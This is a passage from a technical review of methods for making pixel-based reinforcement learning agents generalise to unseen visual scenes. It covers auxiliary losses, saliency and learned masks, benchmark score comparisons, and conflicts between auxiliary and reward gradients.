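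More seriously, a loss for predicting the next features can favour discarding information the agent needs. Suppose a signal light switches at random and determines which action earns a reward. If a feature codes the light as −1 or +1, the best possible prediction of its next value is 0, with a squared error of 1 at every step. Leaving the light out of the features brings that error to zero, so only the reward-based losses would push the encoder to keep it.

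An alternative, inverse dynamics, trains a model to infer the agent's action from the features before and after it. This favours whatever the agent controls and lets the encoder drop the cloud. *Learning Action-based Representations Using Invariance* (2024) extends this idea with a version of bisimulation that compares controllability instead of reward, so it can train without reward. But the agent does not control the signal light either, so the encoder can drop that too.

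The table shows what each loss favours in principle, if it acts alone and the encoder has enough room.

| Loss | Robot's pose | Drifting cloud | Random flicker | Random signal light that affects reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction | keeps | keeps | keeps | keeps, if large enough |
| Contrast with crops | keeps | keeps | keeps | keeps |
| Forward prediction | keeps | keeps | can drop | can drop |
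| Inverse dynamics | keeps | can drop | can drop | can drop |
| Bisimulation | keeps, if it affects reward | drops | drops | keeps |

Only bisimulation sorts all four correctly, and it depends on rewards that the agent may not have found yet.

Wang and colleagues argue that T2RD approximates bisimulation, since its prediction loss covers transitions and SAC's critic supplies the reward. But a bisimulation metric specifies how far apart different states should be, and T2RD's three losses compare different states only through the prediction from one moment to the next. Wang and colleagues would need to prove that distances between features are close to the metric, but their theorem on the accuracy of Q-values assumes this.

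In both T2RD and VIGOR, the reward reaches the encoder through the value losses. These losses push the encoder to keep information about the signal light, because the critic cannot predict returns without it. They do much less to remove information about the cloud, because the critic's head can filter it out.

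## How do masking methods decide what an agent may ignore?

Masking methods act on an image's pixels, whereas the auxiliary losses in the previous section shape the features that the encoder computes from the image. A mask M gives each pixel a number between 0 and 1, and s ⊙ M is the image s with each pixel multiplied by its number, so 0 turns a pixel black and 1 leaves it unchanged.

Hiding a pixel is harmless only if the task does not depend on it, and researchers can disagree about whether it does. In a driving example, Ma and colleagues list the number of people walking beside the road among the details irrelevant to the task. But *Focus On What Matters*, which introduced the masking method SMG, gives pedestrians as an example of task-relevant objects. A method that masks irrelevant regions therefore needs a rule or training signal to determine which regions are irrelevant.

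### Random masks and masks for prediction

Random masks, such as cutout's black patches, are chosen without estimating which parts of the image are relevant. Spectrum random masking (SRM), which Huang and colleagues proposed in 2022, converts the image into spatial frequencies, removes a random selection of them and converts the rest back. Low frequencies carry broad areas of light and colour, while high frequencies carry edges and fine texture. SRM therefore removes some kinds of detail across the whole image instead of blanking out one place.

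A critic trained on such images must predict the same value whatever the mask has removed, which favours using several cues. Suppose a robot's torso and its shadow each reveal the state's value exactly, and the critic predicts the value as a weighted sum of the two cues. A mask hides each cue independently 20% of the time, setting it to zero. If the critic uses only one cue, its expected squared error is at least 0.20 times the squared value. If it weights both equally, the error can fall to about 0.12 times the squared value. Random masking spreads the critic's reliance over the torso and the shadow, but it does not identify the shadow as the cue that may be missing in another scene.

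Mask-based latent reconstruction (MLR; Yu et al., 2022) hides random parts of the input to train the encoder to support predictions of what is missing, not to mark those parts as irrelevant. *MaDi* (Grooten, Tomilin et al., 2023) describes MLR as predicting pixels, but it predicts features. The encoder has to capture enough of the visible scene to infer the hidden parts, and that can include the background.

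### Masks from the network's own sensitivity

The other methods use masks to separate what matters from what does not. Task-aware Lipschitz data augmentation (TLDA), from 2022, finds the pixels whose perturbation greatly changes the network's output and augments only the rest, according to *Salience-Invariant Consistent Policy Learning for Generalization in Visual Reinforcement Learning* (Sun, Tu and colleagues, 2025). The network's current behaviour determines which pixels are augmented, so TLDA trains the agent to ignore changes in pixels that it already barely uses.

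Bertoin, Zouitine and colleagues (2022), in *Look where you look! Saliency-guided Q-networks for generalization in visual Reinforcement Learning*, take the mask from the critic's gradient. Their method, SGQN, calculates how much Q(s, a) would change if each pixel changed slightly, which gives a saliency map. The mask M keeps the most salient 5% of pixels, or 2% on tasks with small moving objects. In an 84 × 84 image, that is about 353 or 141 of the 7,056 pixels. A consistency loss then trains the critic to give the masked image the same value as the full one:

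L_C = (Q(s, a) − Q(s ⊙ M, a))²

SGQN also has a mask-prediction loss. A decoder receives the action and the features of an overlaid view, and must reproduce the mask of the clean image.

The consistency loss trains the critic to give the same Q-value whether the less salient pixels are left unchanged or blacked out, but it never uses a different background. The mask-prediction loss uses other backgrounds, but it only requires the locations of the salient pixels to be predictable from the features, which is a weaker condition than feature invariance.

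Together, the consistency loss and the mask-prediction loss improved scores by more than the sum of their separate gains. On five tasks with hard video backgrounds, plain SAC averaged 126. Adding only the consistency loss raised this to 362, adding only mask prediction raised it to 375, and adding both raised it to 747. Bertoin and colleagues explain that the consistency loss sharpens the saliency maps, which then serve as better labels for mask prediction.

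SCPL, the method of Sun and colleagues, applies saliency to augmented images as well. It trains the critic on clean and augmented views with a shared Q-target, as SVEA does, and adds

L_QC = (Q(s ⊙ M_s, a) − Q(s, a))² + (Q(t(s) ⊙ M_t, a) − Q(t(s), a))²

SCPL computes M_s from the critic's gradient on the clean view and M_t from the critic's gradient on the augmented view. It also predicts rewards and next features, and penalises differences between the policies on the two views.

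L_QC does not require the two masks to agree. If the critic responds to an edge in the overlaid photograph, L_QC does not penalise M_t for keeping that edge. The pressure to ignore the photograph comes from the shared Q-target, which a random photograph cannot help predict.

### Masks that learn from the critic's loss

MaDi places a small network, the Masker, in front of the encoder. The Masker outputs a number between 0 and 1 for every pixel of each frame. Each pixel is multiplied by its number, and the actor and critic receive only the resulting image, s ⊙ M(s), in training and at test time. The Masker has no loss of its own and learns from SVEA's critic loss, which trains the Q-values of the clean and overlaid views, after masking, to match the same target.

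If the Masker hides a pixel that the critic needs, the critic's loss rises, so training tends to keep that pixel visible. Irrelevant pixels raise the loss only if they vary. Overlay makes them vary by adding a different photograph each time the same stored transition is sampled, so dimming the background reduces the critic's error.

Grooten and colleagues' own comparison shows how much the Masker depends on augmentation, although they say it learns from the reward signal alone. The scores below are averages over six tasks with hard video backgrounds.

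| | Without Masker | With Masker |
|---|---|---|
| SAC, no augmentation | 175 | 183 |
| SVEA with overlay | 481 | 664 |

Without overlay, the Masker made almost no difference. Leaving an unchanging wall visible doesn't increase the critic's loss, so minimising that loss does little to train the Masker to hide it. The choice of augmentation also mattered, as MaDi averaged 156, below plain SAC, when random convolution replaced overlay.

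Grooten and colleagues formally define a distraction as a pixel that never alters the optimal policy or the optimal Q-values when it alone is changed. They conclude that an optimal policy can safely do without distractions, but the definition has a gap because it considers pixels one at a time. If a red target covers 20 pixels and remains recognisable when any one of them changes, each of the 20 could count as a distraction, yet masking them all would remove the target. MaDi's training avoids this mistake because the critic's loss depends on the whole mask at once.

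*DeGuV* (Pham, Chi and colleagues, 2025) keeps this form of training but computes the mask from a depth image, which records how far away each point is. Depth stays the same when colours and lighting change, so the mask should too. In one example from a lifting task, DeGuV left 16% of the image visible in both an easy and a hard test scene, whereas MaDi left 76% visible in the easy scene and 54% in the hard one. DeGuV also trains the encoder with a contrastive loss that makes the features of masked views agree. Pham and colleagues did not test their method without the depth mask, so we cannot tell from its returns how much the mask contributed.

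MaDi's printed algorithm applies the mask before the augmentation. In that order, an overlaid photograph would cover the areas the mask had turned black, so masking more of the image would not remove the photograph, and the incentive that shapes the mask would be missing. Other passages in the paper suggest the opposite order, which the code may follow.

### Separating foreground from background

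SMG has two branches, each with an encoder and a decoder. The foreground branch draws an image o⁺ and a mask M, the background branch draws an image o⁻, and together they have to reproduce the observation:

o′ = o⁺ ⊙ M + o⁻ ⊙ (1 − M)

The critic and actor use only the foreground features.

Reconstruction alone cannot determine the split, because any mask would reproduce the image perfectly if both branches reconstructed all of it. SMG therefore adds a loss that pushes the average of M towards a preset ratio. It also uses the mask to paste a random photograph behind the foreground, and trains the background branch to reconstruct that photograph. Another loss trains the foreground features to be predictive of the agent's action, and the critic's loss adds information about the reward. Finally, SMG trains the masked foreground and the Q-value to stay the same when the image is altered.

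In the ablations in *Focus On What Matters*, removing the ratio loss turned the mask almost entirely white, so nearly everything counted as foreground, and scores with hard video backgrounds fell by 30% on average. Removing the background loss let the background branch take over the whole image, and scores fell by 23%. This second drop varied widely between tasks. The score for spinning an object with a finger fell from 910 to 412, while the score for swinging up a pole on a cart fell only from 764 to 763.

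PQDA takes the mask from outside the agent's training. Zhou and colleagues use a Gaussian mixture model, a standard tool for finding moving objects in video. It estimates, from recent frames, how likely each colour is at a given pixel when the pixel shows background. A pixel x counts as foreground if its current colour is improbable:

M(x) = 1 if p(x | background) < c, and 0 otherwise

where c is a fixed threshold. PQDA computes the mask once, when the agent collects the frame, and stores it in the replay buffer. The augmented view is then

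t(s) = J(s) ⊙ M + b ⊙ (1 − M)

where J applies colour jitter and b is a random photograph. The Q-consistency loss discussed earlier ties this view to the clean one. Reward has no influence on the mask, which depends only on changes in the image over time.

| Method | Source of the mask | What training makes equal | Mask applied at test time |
|---|---|---|---|
| TLDA | Network's sensitivity to each pixel | Outputs when the less sensitive pixels change | No |
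| SGQN | Critic's gradient | Q-values with and without the less salient pixels | No |
| SCPL | Critic's gradient on each view | As SGQN, on both views; also Q-values and policies across views | No |
| MaDi | Network trained by the critic's loss | Q-values across views, after masking | Yes |
| DeGuV | As MaDi, with depth as input | Q-values and features across views, after masking | Yes |
| SMG | Reconstruction, preset size, actions and reward | Foreground images and Q-values across views | No |
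| PQDA | Movement | Q-values when foreground colour and background change | No |

Using a mask at test time adds a risk, because a masking error in an unfamiliar scene can hide information when the agent has to act.

### Can a mask hide what the critic has not yet learned to use?

A saliency mask shows which pixels the critic currently uses, and these may be the wrong ones early in training. If the mask leaves out a goal because the critic has not yet learned to use it, the consistency loss penalises the critic for starting to use it.

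A simple calculation shows how strong this effect is. Suppose the goal should change the Q-value by c, but in the critic it currently changes the value by u. The ordinary critic loss contributes (c − u)². While the goal lies outside the mask, u is also the difference between the full and masked values, so a consistency loss with weight λ adds λu². The sum is lowest at

u = c / (1 + λ)

With λ = 0.5, the weight in SCPL, the critic would learn two thirds of the goal's effect, so the mask weakens the learning signal without blocking it. As u grows, the critic's gradient at the goal's pixels also grows. Once those pixels rank among the top 5%, they enter the mask and the penalty disappears. If other pixels with larger gradients fill the top 5%, the goal's pixels stay outside the mask. When two objects affect the value equally, the smaller one has the larger average gradient per pixel, so small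 size does not put an object at a disadvantage in this ranking.

Bertoin and colleagues discuss this circularity and argue that an untrained critic has random gradients, so its mask keeps pixels scattered over the whole image, and that neighbouring pixels are redundant enough for the critic to learn from this sample. This argument is weaker for small objects. If the mask keeps 5% of pixels at random, an object of 100 pixels has a 99% chance of keeping at least one of them in a given frame. A ball of 9 pixels has a 37% chance, or 17% if the mask keeps only 2%. They argue more convincingly that the ordinary critic loss can correct a bad initial mask because it still uses the full image.

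SGQN did learn a task with a small ball, scoring 971 out of 1,000 at catching it in a cup in the training scene with a mask that kept 2% of the image. But critic-derived masks may still limit generalisation. When Zhou and colleagues replaced SGQN's mask with their motion-based one, its average score on five tasks with altered colours and backgrounds rose from 691 to 803. The same replacement raised SMG's score from 763 to 808. These comparisons don't isolate the effect of circularity, because the masks also differ in coverage. A motion mask can cover a whole robot, while SGQN's mask covers a fixed share of the image.

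MaDi's mask values begin near 0.5, which dims the whole image evenly. Later in training, a pixel whose mask value falls close to 0 can be hard to restore. The Masker ends in a sigmoid function, whose slope at an output of m is m(1 − m). The slope is 0.25 at m = 0.5 and about 0.01 at m = 0.01, so the gradient that could restore a nearly hidden pixel is about 25 times weaker. DeGuV ends in a Hardtanh function, which has zero slope for inputs below zero. A pixel in that range can be restored only if gradients from other pixels change the weights they share.

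Grooten and colleagues occasionally saw masks turn completely black with an augmentation called splice, which relies on preset colour thresholds. They do not know why this happened. A flat sigmoid could explain why a mask stays black, but not why it turns black. Splice still averaged 751 with hard video backgrounds, compared with 664 for overlay, so the failures hurt performance but were not typical.

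### How accurate does the mask have to be?

Bertoin and colleagues chose SGQN's threshold after a quick look at the resulting masks, and Sun and colleagues did much the same for SCPL. The number of pixels each method keeps therefore reflects a person's view of what matters.

Both groups also tried looser masks. With hard video backgrounds, keeping 5% of the pixels instead of 2% lowered SGQN's score on the cart-and-pole task from 569 to 457, but made no clear difference on the ball-in-cup task (782 and 789). SCPL was less sensitive, and keeping 10% instead of 5% lowered its scores on three tasks by between 3 and 24 points. These tests show that keeping too much background can hurt performance, but not what happens when the mask is too small to cover everything the agent needs. Bertoin and colleagues acknowledge that SGQN might do badly if every pixel mattered, but consider such tasks unrealistic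 because images are usually redundant.

Sun and colleagues measured how well each critic's salient pixels matched the task-relevant regions in hard video scenes. The F1 score combines the share of marked pixels that are relevant with the share of relevant pixels that are marked. AUC measures how well the saliency values rank relevant pixels above irrelevant ones, whatever the threshold. The last column gives the reported average return for the same five tasks.

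| Method | F1 | AUC | Average return |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVEA | 0.462 | 0.833 | 467 |
| SGQN | 0.463 | 0.862 | 747 |
| SCPL | 0.566 | 0.908 | 853 |

SGQN scored 280 points more than SVEA with practically the same F1, so a better match between mask and object cannot fully explain the higher score. A fixed mask size also limits F1. If a robot covers 10% of the image and the mask keeps 5%, a mask that lies entirely on the robot has an F1 of only 0.67.

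Two other results suggest that a cleaner mask does not always help. On a real robot arm, MaDi produced somewhat clearer masks with random convolution than with overlay but earned slightly less reward. Grooten and colleagues think overlay helped train the encoder because the imperfect mask let through some of each photograph. On the tasks Zhou and colleagues tested, PQDA averaged 816 with the true outline of the foreground and 822 with the approximate, motion-based mask.

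### Why stationary and small objects can disappear

A motion-based mask can miss an object that matters but does not move. For example, if one colour channel of a pixel inside a red goal disc has stayed close to 200, with a standard deviation of 5, a Gaussian fitted to this history has a density of about 0.08 at 200. With a density threshold of 0.001, the value would have to change by about 15 before the pixel counted as foreground. A dark robot arm passing over the disc would easily cause such a change, but the disc itself stays still, so PQDA would treat it as background and replace it with part of a photograph. A robot that stands still for long enough can also be treated as background.

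The damage depends on where the loss has a stop-gradient. Suppose moving left is worth 10 when the goal is on the left and 2 when it is on the right. If the augmented images do not show the goal, the critic has to give both cases the same value, and the best fit is 6. A consistency loss without a stop-gradient also pulls the values for the clean images towards 6. If it has the same weight as the ordinary loss, those values settle at 8 and 4, which halves the difference between them. A stop-gradient on the clean values would remove this direct pull, though training on the augmented images could still shift them through the shared network weights.

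Zhou and colleagues tested PQDA on a task that could reveal this problem, in which a robot has to reach a red disc on a table, but the scores are in an appendix that the proceedings version does not include. In their five DeepMind Control Suite tasks, the relevant part of the image is mainly the moving body or an object it moves. PQDA also scored higher than the comparison methods on a task in which a robot puts a peg into a box, which presumably stays still for most of an episode. That result is encouraging, but the critic also received clean images showing the box, and if the box was always in the same place, the agent would hardly need to see it.

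DeGuV's mask network cannot pick out a coloured mark painted on a table from depth, because the mark is at the same distance as the surface around it. The network could keep the whole table visible, but that would also keep the table's changing texture. The DeGuV tests used objects with distinct shapes, such as a cube and a door.

SMG will probably have trouble with small objects, as other reconstruction methods do. Its preset ratio also limits how much of the image can count as foreground. *Focus On What Matters* warns that performance may decline when a scene contains many relevant objects, such as a street full of pedestrians. It also reports that the exact ratio makes little difference, but its main experiments used a single robot with few objects around it.

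### Why keeping an object does not make the agent robust to its colour

A mask that keeps an object also keeps its colours. If the simulated walker is yellow in every training image, it stays yellow however often the background is replaced. The critic can therefore learn to locate the walker by its yellow pixels. Its Q-values will then be the same for every background in training, but it may still fail when the walker is orange.

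PQDA's colour jitter is meant to prevent this. In tests that changed both the colours and the background, PQDA averaged 822 with jitter on the foreground and photographs behind it, 772 with photographs alone, and 761 with ordinary overlay. Zhou and colleagues' formula for overlay blends the photograph into every pixel, including the robot's, although they say that overlay leaves the foreground's appearance unchanged. Overlay therefore varies the foreground's colours, but it also obscures the robot's shape.

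SMG can gain some robustness to colour because it also trains on overlaid images and requires the masked foreground to match the clean version. In one test image with an orange walker, its foreground branch still produced a yellow one. This robustness helps as long as the right action does not depend on colour.

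## How much do these methods improve performance in unseen scenes?

Scores for the same method can differ widely between papers. When a simulated walker has to stand upright in front of hard video backgrounds, SODA averages 406 in *Focus On What Matters* and 771 in the T2RD paper by Wang and colleagues. It is therefore safest to compare methods within one paper's table.

### Changed colours and video backgrounds

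Zhou and colleagues compared PQDA with six other methods on the colour and video tests of DMControl-GB. The table shows average scores across five tasks, each with a maximum score of 1,000.

| Method | Mild colour changes | Strong colour changes | Easy video | Hard video |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | 350 | 314 | 267 | 116 |
| SRM | 726 | 616 | 630 | 239 |
| SODA | 634 | 512 | 578 | 271 |
| SVEA | 736 | 646 | 686 | 426 |
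| SGQN | 728 | 593 | 733 | 590 |
| SMG | 807 | 697 | 801 | 749 |
| PQDA | 836 | 821 | 831 | 754 |

SAC, the baseline, has no protection against visual change. The other methods differ most on the hard video test, which also removes the floor and the robot's shadow. SRM, SGQN and SVEA score within 10 points of each other under mild colour changes, but their scores range from 239 to 590 on hard video. The two highest scorers, SMG and PQDA, both paste random photographs behind the robot during training, so their training images closely resemble the test.

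PQDA's average lead of 5 points over SMG on hard video is weak evidence that it performs better. If PQDA's scores are averages over four runs, as SMG's are, the standard error of the difference is about 12 points. PQDA led by an average of 35 points on four of the five tasks, but on the fifth, which involves making a simulated cheetah run, it scored 185 and SMG scored 303.

PQDA scored 414 on the cheetah task with easy video, where the floor stays visible. The camera follows the cheetah, so the floor moves across the image, and PQDA's motion-based mask may treat it as foreground. If so, PQDA never trained on images without the floor, which the hard test removes. This explanation is uncertain because the floor also moves in the walking task, where PQDA's score fell only from 945 to 844.

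Zhou and colleagues also built a test that changes the robot's colours and the background together. With strong colour changes and hard video, PQDA averaged 708, compared with 531 for SMG. PQDA trains with colour jitter, which prepares it for this test. When only the background changes, the two methods score almost the same.

### Seven kinds of distraction

Park and colleagues tested a wider range of changes. They varied the colours of the robot and background, background videos, the camera's position, and the light's position, colour and movement. They tested each change separately at two strengths on six Control Suite tasks, and combined changes within each scene on four Robosuite tasks. Each score is the average of ten training runs.

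DrQ-v2 is a successor to DrQ that trains with small shifts only, and SimGRL trains on images with both shifts and overlays. The table's last column averages only the middle half of the Robosuite scores, which limits the influence of a few very good or bad results.

| Method | Control Suite, mean | Robosuite, mean | Robosuite, middle half |
|---|---|---|---|
| TD-MPC2 | 599 | 40 | 1.7 |
| DrQ-v2 | 626 | 41 | 15.7 |
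| SimGRL | 710 | 40 | 7.2 |
| SVEA | 726 | 83 | 38.7 |
| SRM | 752 | 92 | 50.5 |
| VIGOR | 778 | 132 | 58.7 |

Comparing VIGOR with TD-MPC2, the agent it builds on, gives the clearest estimate of what a generalisation method adds. VIGOR raised the mean by 30% on the Control Suite and more than tripled it on Robosuite. When Park and colleagues added VIGOR to DreamerV3, a world-model agent that reconstructs images, DreamerV3's mean rose from 635 to 768 on the Control Suite and from 64 to 98 on Robosuite.

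VIGOR's lead over the other methods is less clear. It beat SRM by only 3.4% on the Control Suite. On Robosuite it led by 44% on the mean but only 16% on the middle half of scores, where the 95% confidence intervals overlap (50.8 to 67.2 for VIGOR and 45.5 to 55.6 for SRM). About nine tenths of its lead on the mean came from two tasks, putting a peg in a hole and opening a door. VIGOR also had the highest score for placing a nut on a peg, but that score was only 15.5 in episodes of up to 500 steps.

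### Why do SRM and SVEA change places?

SVEA beats SRM in all four columns of Zhou and colleagues' table, but SRM beats SVEA on both of Park and colleagues' benchmarks. Random variation between runs could explain SVEA's 10-point lead under mild colour changes, but it is unlikely to explain the 187-point lead on hard video, which has a standard error of about 30.

The studies differ partly in their mix of tests. Hard video is one of the 14 conditions in Park and colleagues' Control Suite average, so a 187-point lead there would raise SVEA's average by only 13 points. Three of Park and colleagues' seven distractions involve lighting, which Zhou and colleagues did not test.

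SRM may suit lighting changes better than video backgrounds. Its masks remove spatial frequencies, whereas SVEA's overlays add unrelated scenery, much as a video background does. Yuan and colleagues found that SRM generalised best in a driving simulator, where rain and darkness change the image's frequencies, but did not generalise to moving video backgrounds in Robosuite.

The choice of tests and tasks can change a method's ranking. SimGRL had the highest score on hard video in Park and colleagues' tests, but came fourth on the Control Suite overall. Most of that deficit comes from the running cheetah task, on which it scored 206. Without this task, SimGRL would average 811, close to SRM's 814 and above SVEA's 786.

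The training set-ups also differ. Zhou and colleagues appear to have copied their scores for the older methods from *Focus On What Matters*, since the scores match exactly on video backgrounds and the peg-in-box task. *Focus On What Matters* built every method on SAC, used a batch size of 64 and ran each method four times, mostly for 500,000 steps. Zhou and colleagues' article does not give PQDA's batch size or number of runs, so the comparison may not be fair.

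Park and colleagues instead ran SVEA and SRM with the RL-ViGen code, using batches of 256 or 512 and a million gradient steps. Their Q-targets add up three steps of recorded reward, instead of one, before using the critic's estimate. Yuan and colleagues wrote RL-ViGen's shared code because the original methods used different base algorithms and settings, and even small differences in implementation could substantially change the results. They also retuned some of the methods.

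Since the tests and the training set-ups changed together, the two papers do not show which caused SRM and SVEA to change places.

The ranking also depends on how Park and colleagues chose methods. They required official code or an implementation in a recognised benchmark, and left out methods whose published scores they could not roughly reproduce. This guards against unfairly weak baselines but can also exclude strong competitors. Their table omits SGQN, SMG and PQDA, the three methods that did best on hard video in Zhou and colleagues' comparison, so it does not show whether VIGOR would beat them.

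### How much of a lead comes from the augmentation?

Wang and colleagues tested T2RD on five Control Suite tasks, with five runs per method. Their comparison includes PIE-G, which uses an encoder pretrained on ordinary photographs. The table gives averages across the five tasks, calculated from their results.

| Method | Strong colour changes | Easy video | Hard video |
|---|---|---|---|
| SODA | 826 | 807 | 428 |
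| SVEA | 889 | 848 | 470 |
| PIE-G | 896 | 835 | 680 |
| SGQN | 845 | 897 | 748 |
| T2RD | 924 | 900 | 703 |

T2RD had the best score in 9 of the 15 combinations of task and test, but SGQN had the higher average on hard video. SGQN scored 739 at walking, against T2RD's 444, and 782 at catching a ball in a cup, against T2RD's 616. On the two robot-arm tasks, T2RD averaged 24.1 for reaching, where the next-best method scored 17.2, and 156.7 for putting a peg in a box, where the next-best scored 99.7.

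These comparisons favour T2RD because it was trained with a random choice between convolution and overlay, while SODA and SVEA used only overlay. Wang and colleagues also trained other methods with the combined augmentation on two tasks, which allows a fairer comparison. The scores below are for hard video.

| Method and augmentation | Spinning an object | Swinging up a pole |
|---|---|---|
| SVEA, overlay | 335 | 393 |
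| T2RD, overlay | 464 | 519 |
| SVEA, combined | 650 | 592 |
| T2RD, combined | 833 | 725 |
| SGQN, usual augmentation | 822 | 544 |
| SGQN, combined | 746 | 596 |

In the original comparison, T2RD led SVEA by 498 points on the first task and 332 on the second. The leads fell to 183 and 133 when both methods used the combined augmentation, and to 129 and 126 when both used overlay. T2RD's losses seem to help, but more than half of its original lead on these tasks came from the augmentation.

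Switching from overlay to the combination of augmentations raised T2RD's scores on the two tasks by 369 and 206 points, and SVEA's by 315 and 199. These similar gains give little support to Wang and colleagues' argument that T2RD benefits more than other methods from varied augmentation because it separates content from style. SGQN improved on one task but got worse on the other, so more variety does not help every method.

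How much each augmentation helps depends on the test. Under strong colour changes, SVEA averaged 895 with convolution and 889 with overlay, but on easy video it averaged only 687 with convolution and 848 with overlay. When Park and colleagues trained VIGOR with convolution, it also stayed competitive under colour changes but did much worse with video backgrounds.

T2RD's performance also depended on how often it used each augmentation. On the spinning task with hard video, it scored 459 when it used overlay 10% of the time and convolution the rest, 833 with overlay at 50%, and 703 at 90%. The score at 90% was still much higher than with overlay alone, so even a small share of convolution helped. Wang and colleagues tested these proportions only on this task.

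### What can the test suites detect?

A high score in these tests shows that an agent can do a familiar task despite particular changes in appearance. A low score is harder to interpret, because the agent may have lost its skill in the new scene or never learned the task well. SimGRL's cheetah score of 206 had a standard deviation of only 26 across runs, distractions and distraction strengths. A score this low and steady suggests that the agent never learned to run fast, rather than being slowed by the distractions. Reporting the training-scene score alongside the test score helps to distinguish these explanations.

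Suites that change several things at once also make it hard to find the cause of a failure. In *KAGE-Bench*, Cherepanov and Zelezetsky (2026) address this with a two-dimensional platform game that lets them vary each visual factor separately without changing the rules or rewards. They tested a standard PPO agent on 34 pairs of training and test scenes. Changes to the background, colour or lighting often made it fail, while changes to the character's appearance did much less harm. In several cases the agent kept moving forward but no longer completed the task, so its return understated the failure.

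Methods that handle changes in appearance well may still do poorly under other kinds of change. When Park and colleagues rotated the camera, every method's performance dropped sharply. Yuan and colleagues found that all the methods they tested did poorly on new road layouts and with different robot arms. No method was best across all their tasks. SGQN handled large changes of camera angle best in a robot-hand simulator, but did badly in first-person driving and indoor navigation, where the images contain many objects and do not show the agent.

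The suites are also poor at detecting too much invariance. Most of their visual changes don't affect which action is right, so an agent gains by ignoring them and seldom loses by ignoring more than it should. For example, none of the Control Suite tasks in these comparisons requires the agent to choose between objects by colour, so an encoder that discarded all colour could still score well if it kept the shapes and positions of the moving parts.

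Yuan and colleagues found that DrQ generalised to some degree in the driving simulator. They suggest that its policy had collapsed and produced the same distribution of actions whatever the image showed. Such a policy has perfect policy invariance, so new weather cannot change its choices, but it also cannot react to a car in its path.

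## When does an auxiliary gradient work against the reward gradient?

The gradient of a loss measures how fast the loss changes as each weight of the network increases, and training moves the weights in the opposite direction. When the reinforcement learning loss and an auxiliary loss share an encoder, each training step moves the encoder's weights against the sum of the two gradients, so a step that lowers one loss can raise the other.

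### Direction, size and capacity

Suppose an encoder has two weights. The gradient of the reinforcement learning loss, or reward gradient, is g_R = (2, 0), and the auxiliary gradient is g_A = (−1, 2). Their cosine similarity is

cos = g_R · g_A / (‖g_R‖ ‖g_A‖) = −2 / (2 × 2.24) ≈ −0.45

It is negative, so the gradients conflict. If the auxiliary loss has weight w and the step size η is small, the weights move by −η(g_R + w·g_A), and the losses change by about

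Reward loss: −η(4 − 2w)

Auxiliary loss: −η(5w − 2)

The reward loss falls when w is below 2, and the auxiliary loss falls when w is above 0.4. Between these values, a single step lowers both losses even though their gradients conflict. The conflict slows progress, and at w = 1 the reward loss falls half as fast as it would without the auxiliary loss.

Projection removes the part of the auxiliary gradient that opposes the reward gradient:

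g_A − (g_A · g_R / ‖g_R‖²) g_R = (−1, 2) + ½ (2, 0) = (0, 2)

The reward loss then falls at its full rate for any w. At w = 1 the auxiliary loss still falls, but by 2η instead of 3η. These figures hold only for small steps. A large step along (0, 2) could still raise the reward loss if that loss curves upwards in that direction.

The limit on w depends on the auxiliary gradient's length as well as its direction. If the gradient were ten times as long, the limit would drop from 2 to 0.2.

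Two losses can also conflict because the features have limited capacity. Suppose the value depends only on the robot's position, which has a variance of 1, while an irrelevant background has a variance of 4. A linear encoder that outputs one number can fully store only one of them. If it stores the position, the value error is 0 and the reconstruction error is 4. If it stores the background, both errors are 1. Storing the background therefore gives a lower total loss when the reconstruction loss has a weight above 1/3. A second output would remove the conflict, because the encoder could then store both.

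*Make the Pertinent Salient* (2024) describes this pressure in agents that reconstruct images of distracting scenes. But an auxiliary loss can also help a small encoder. In *Predictive auxiliary objectives in deep RL mimic learning in the brain* (2023), an agent searching for rewards in a simple two-dimensional world needed fewer features if it also learned to predict its next features. Limited capacity becomes a problem when the auxiliary loss favours features that do not help the critic.

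### How common is conflict?

In recent measurements, the cosine between the two objectives' gradients was negative in about half of all updates. *CORD* (2026) trained a language model to shop on a simulated website while imitating another model, and the two gradients conflicted in 1,322 of 2,741 records, or 48.2%. In *AcrossVAM2.0* (2026), which adds a point-tracking loss to a video generator, the gradients conflicted in 41% to 58% of the last 100 updates, depending on the run. The average cosine was within 0.004 of zero in every run, which *AcrossVAM2.0* interprets as frequent conflicts and agreements cancelling out.

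These percentages are weaker evidence of harm than they look. In a space with a million dimensions, the cosine between two unrelated directions is typically about 0.001 in size and is negative half the time. The harm from a conflict depends on how negative the cosine is. If the two gradients are equally long and their cosine is −0.01, the reward loss falls only 1% more slowly than it would with the reward gradient alone.

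The closest measurement to visual reinforcement learning comes from *MInCo* (2025), which studied world models on a walking task with distracting backgrounds. The encoder gradients of the reconstruction loss and the KL term opposed each other more than half the time in four earlier methods, but less than half the time in *MInCo*'s own method. Neither loss is the reward loss, so the result shows that parts of a world model's training can compete, but not that this competition slows reward learning.

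### The main negative result

In *Does Self-supervised Learning Really Improve Reinforcement Learning from Pixels?*, Li, Shang and colleagues (2022) tested the outcome directly by adding 19 self-supervised losses, which take their labels from the data itself, to SAC agents trained on randomly cropped images. Six compared views of an image, two trained the network to identify a rotation or detect swapped frames, and two reconstructed images. The other nine used some of the current features, next features, action and reward to predict the rest.

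Each agent trained for 100,000 steps on six tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, with ten runs per task. Eleven of the 19 losses gave a lower overall score than cropping alone. The eight that helped included CURL, reward prediction and DINO, a loss that makes two views produce similar outputs. SimSiam, another loss of that kind, did worse than SAC without augmentation.

Li and colleagues then used particle swarm optimisation to search for a good combination of six loss weights and two settings for the strength of the crop. This method keeps a population of candidate combinations and moves each one towards the best found so far. The first search tried 50 candidates over 15 generations on a running task, training five agents for each candidate. A later search scored its candidates on all six tasks.

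The table gives average returns over the six tasks, calculated from the published scores. "Large crop" means a crop from 100 × 100 to 84 × 84 pixels, and "small crop" starts from about 88 × 88.

| Method | Augmentation | Average return |
|---|---|---|
| SAC | None | 160 |
| SAC | Small crop | 482 |
| SAC | Large crop | 513 |
| SAC with CURL's loss | Large crop | 524 |
| SAC with reward prediction | Large crop | 604 |
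| SAC with DINO's loss | Large crop | 638 |
| DrQ | Large crop | 629 |
| First searched combination | Small crop | 640 |
| Six-task searched combination | Small crop | 669 |
| RAD | Mostly random translation | 666 |
| DrQ | Small shift | 690 |

Even the best combination the search found scored 21 points below DrQ, which has no self-supervised loss. That gap is smaller than the standard error of about 27, so the two are roughly level. The search had the advantage of choosing its weights on the same six tasks used for the final score.

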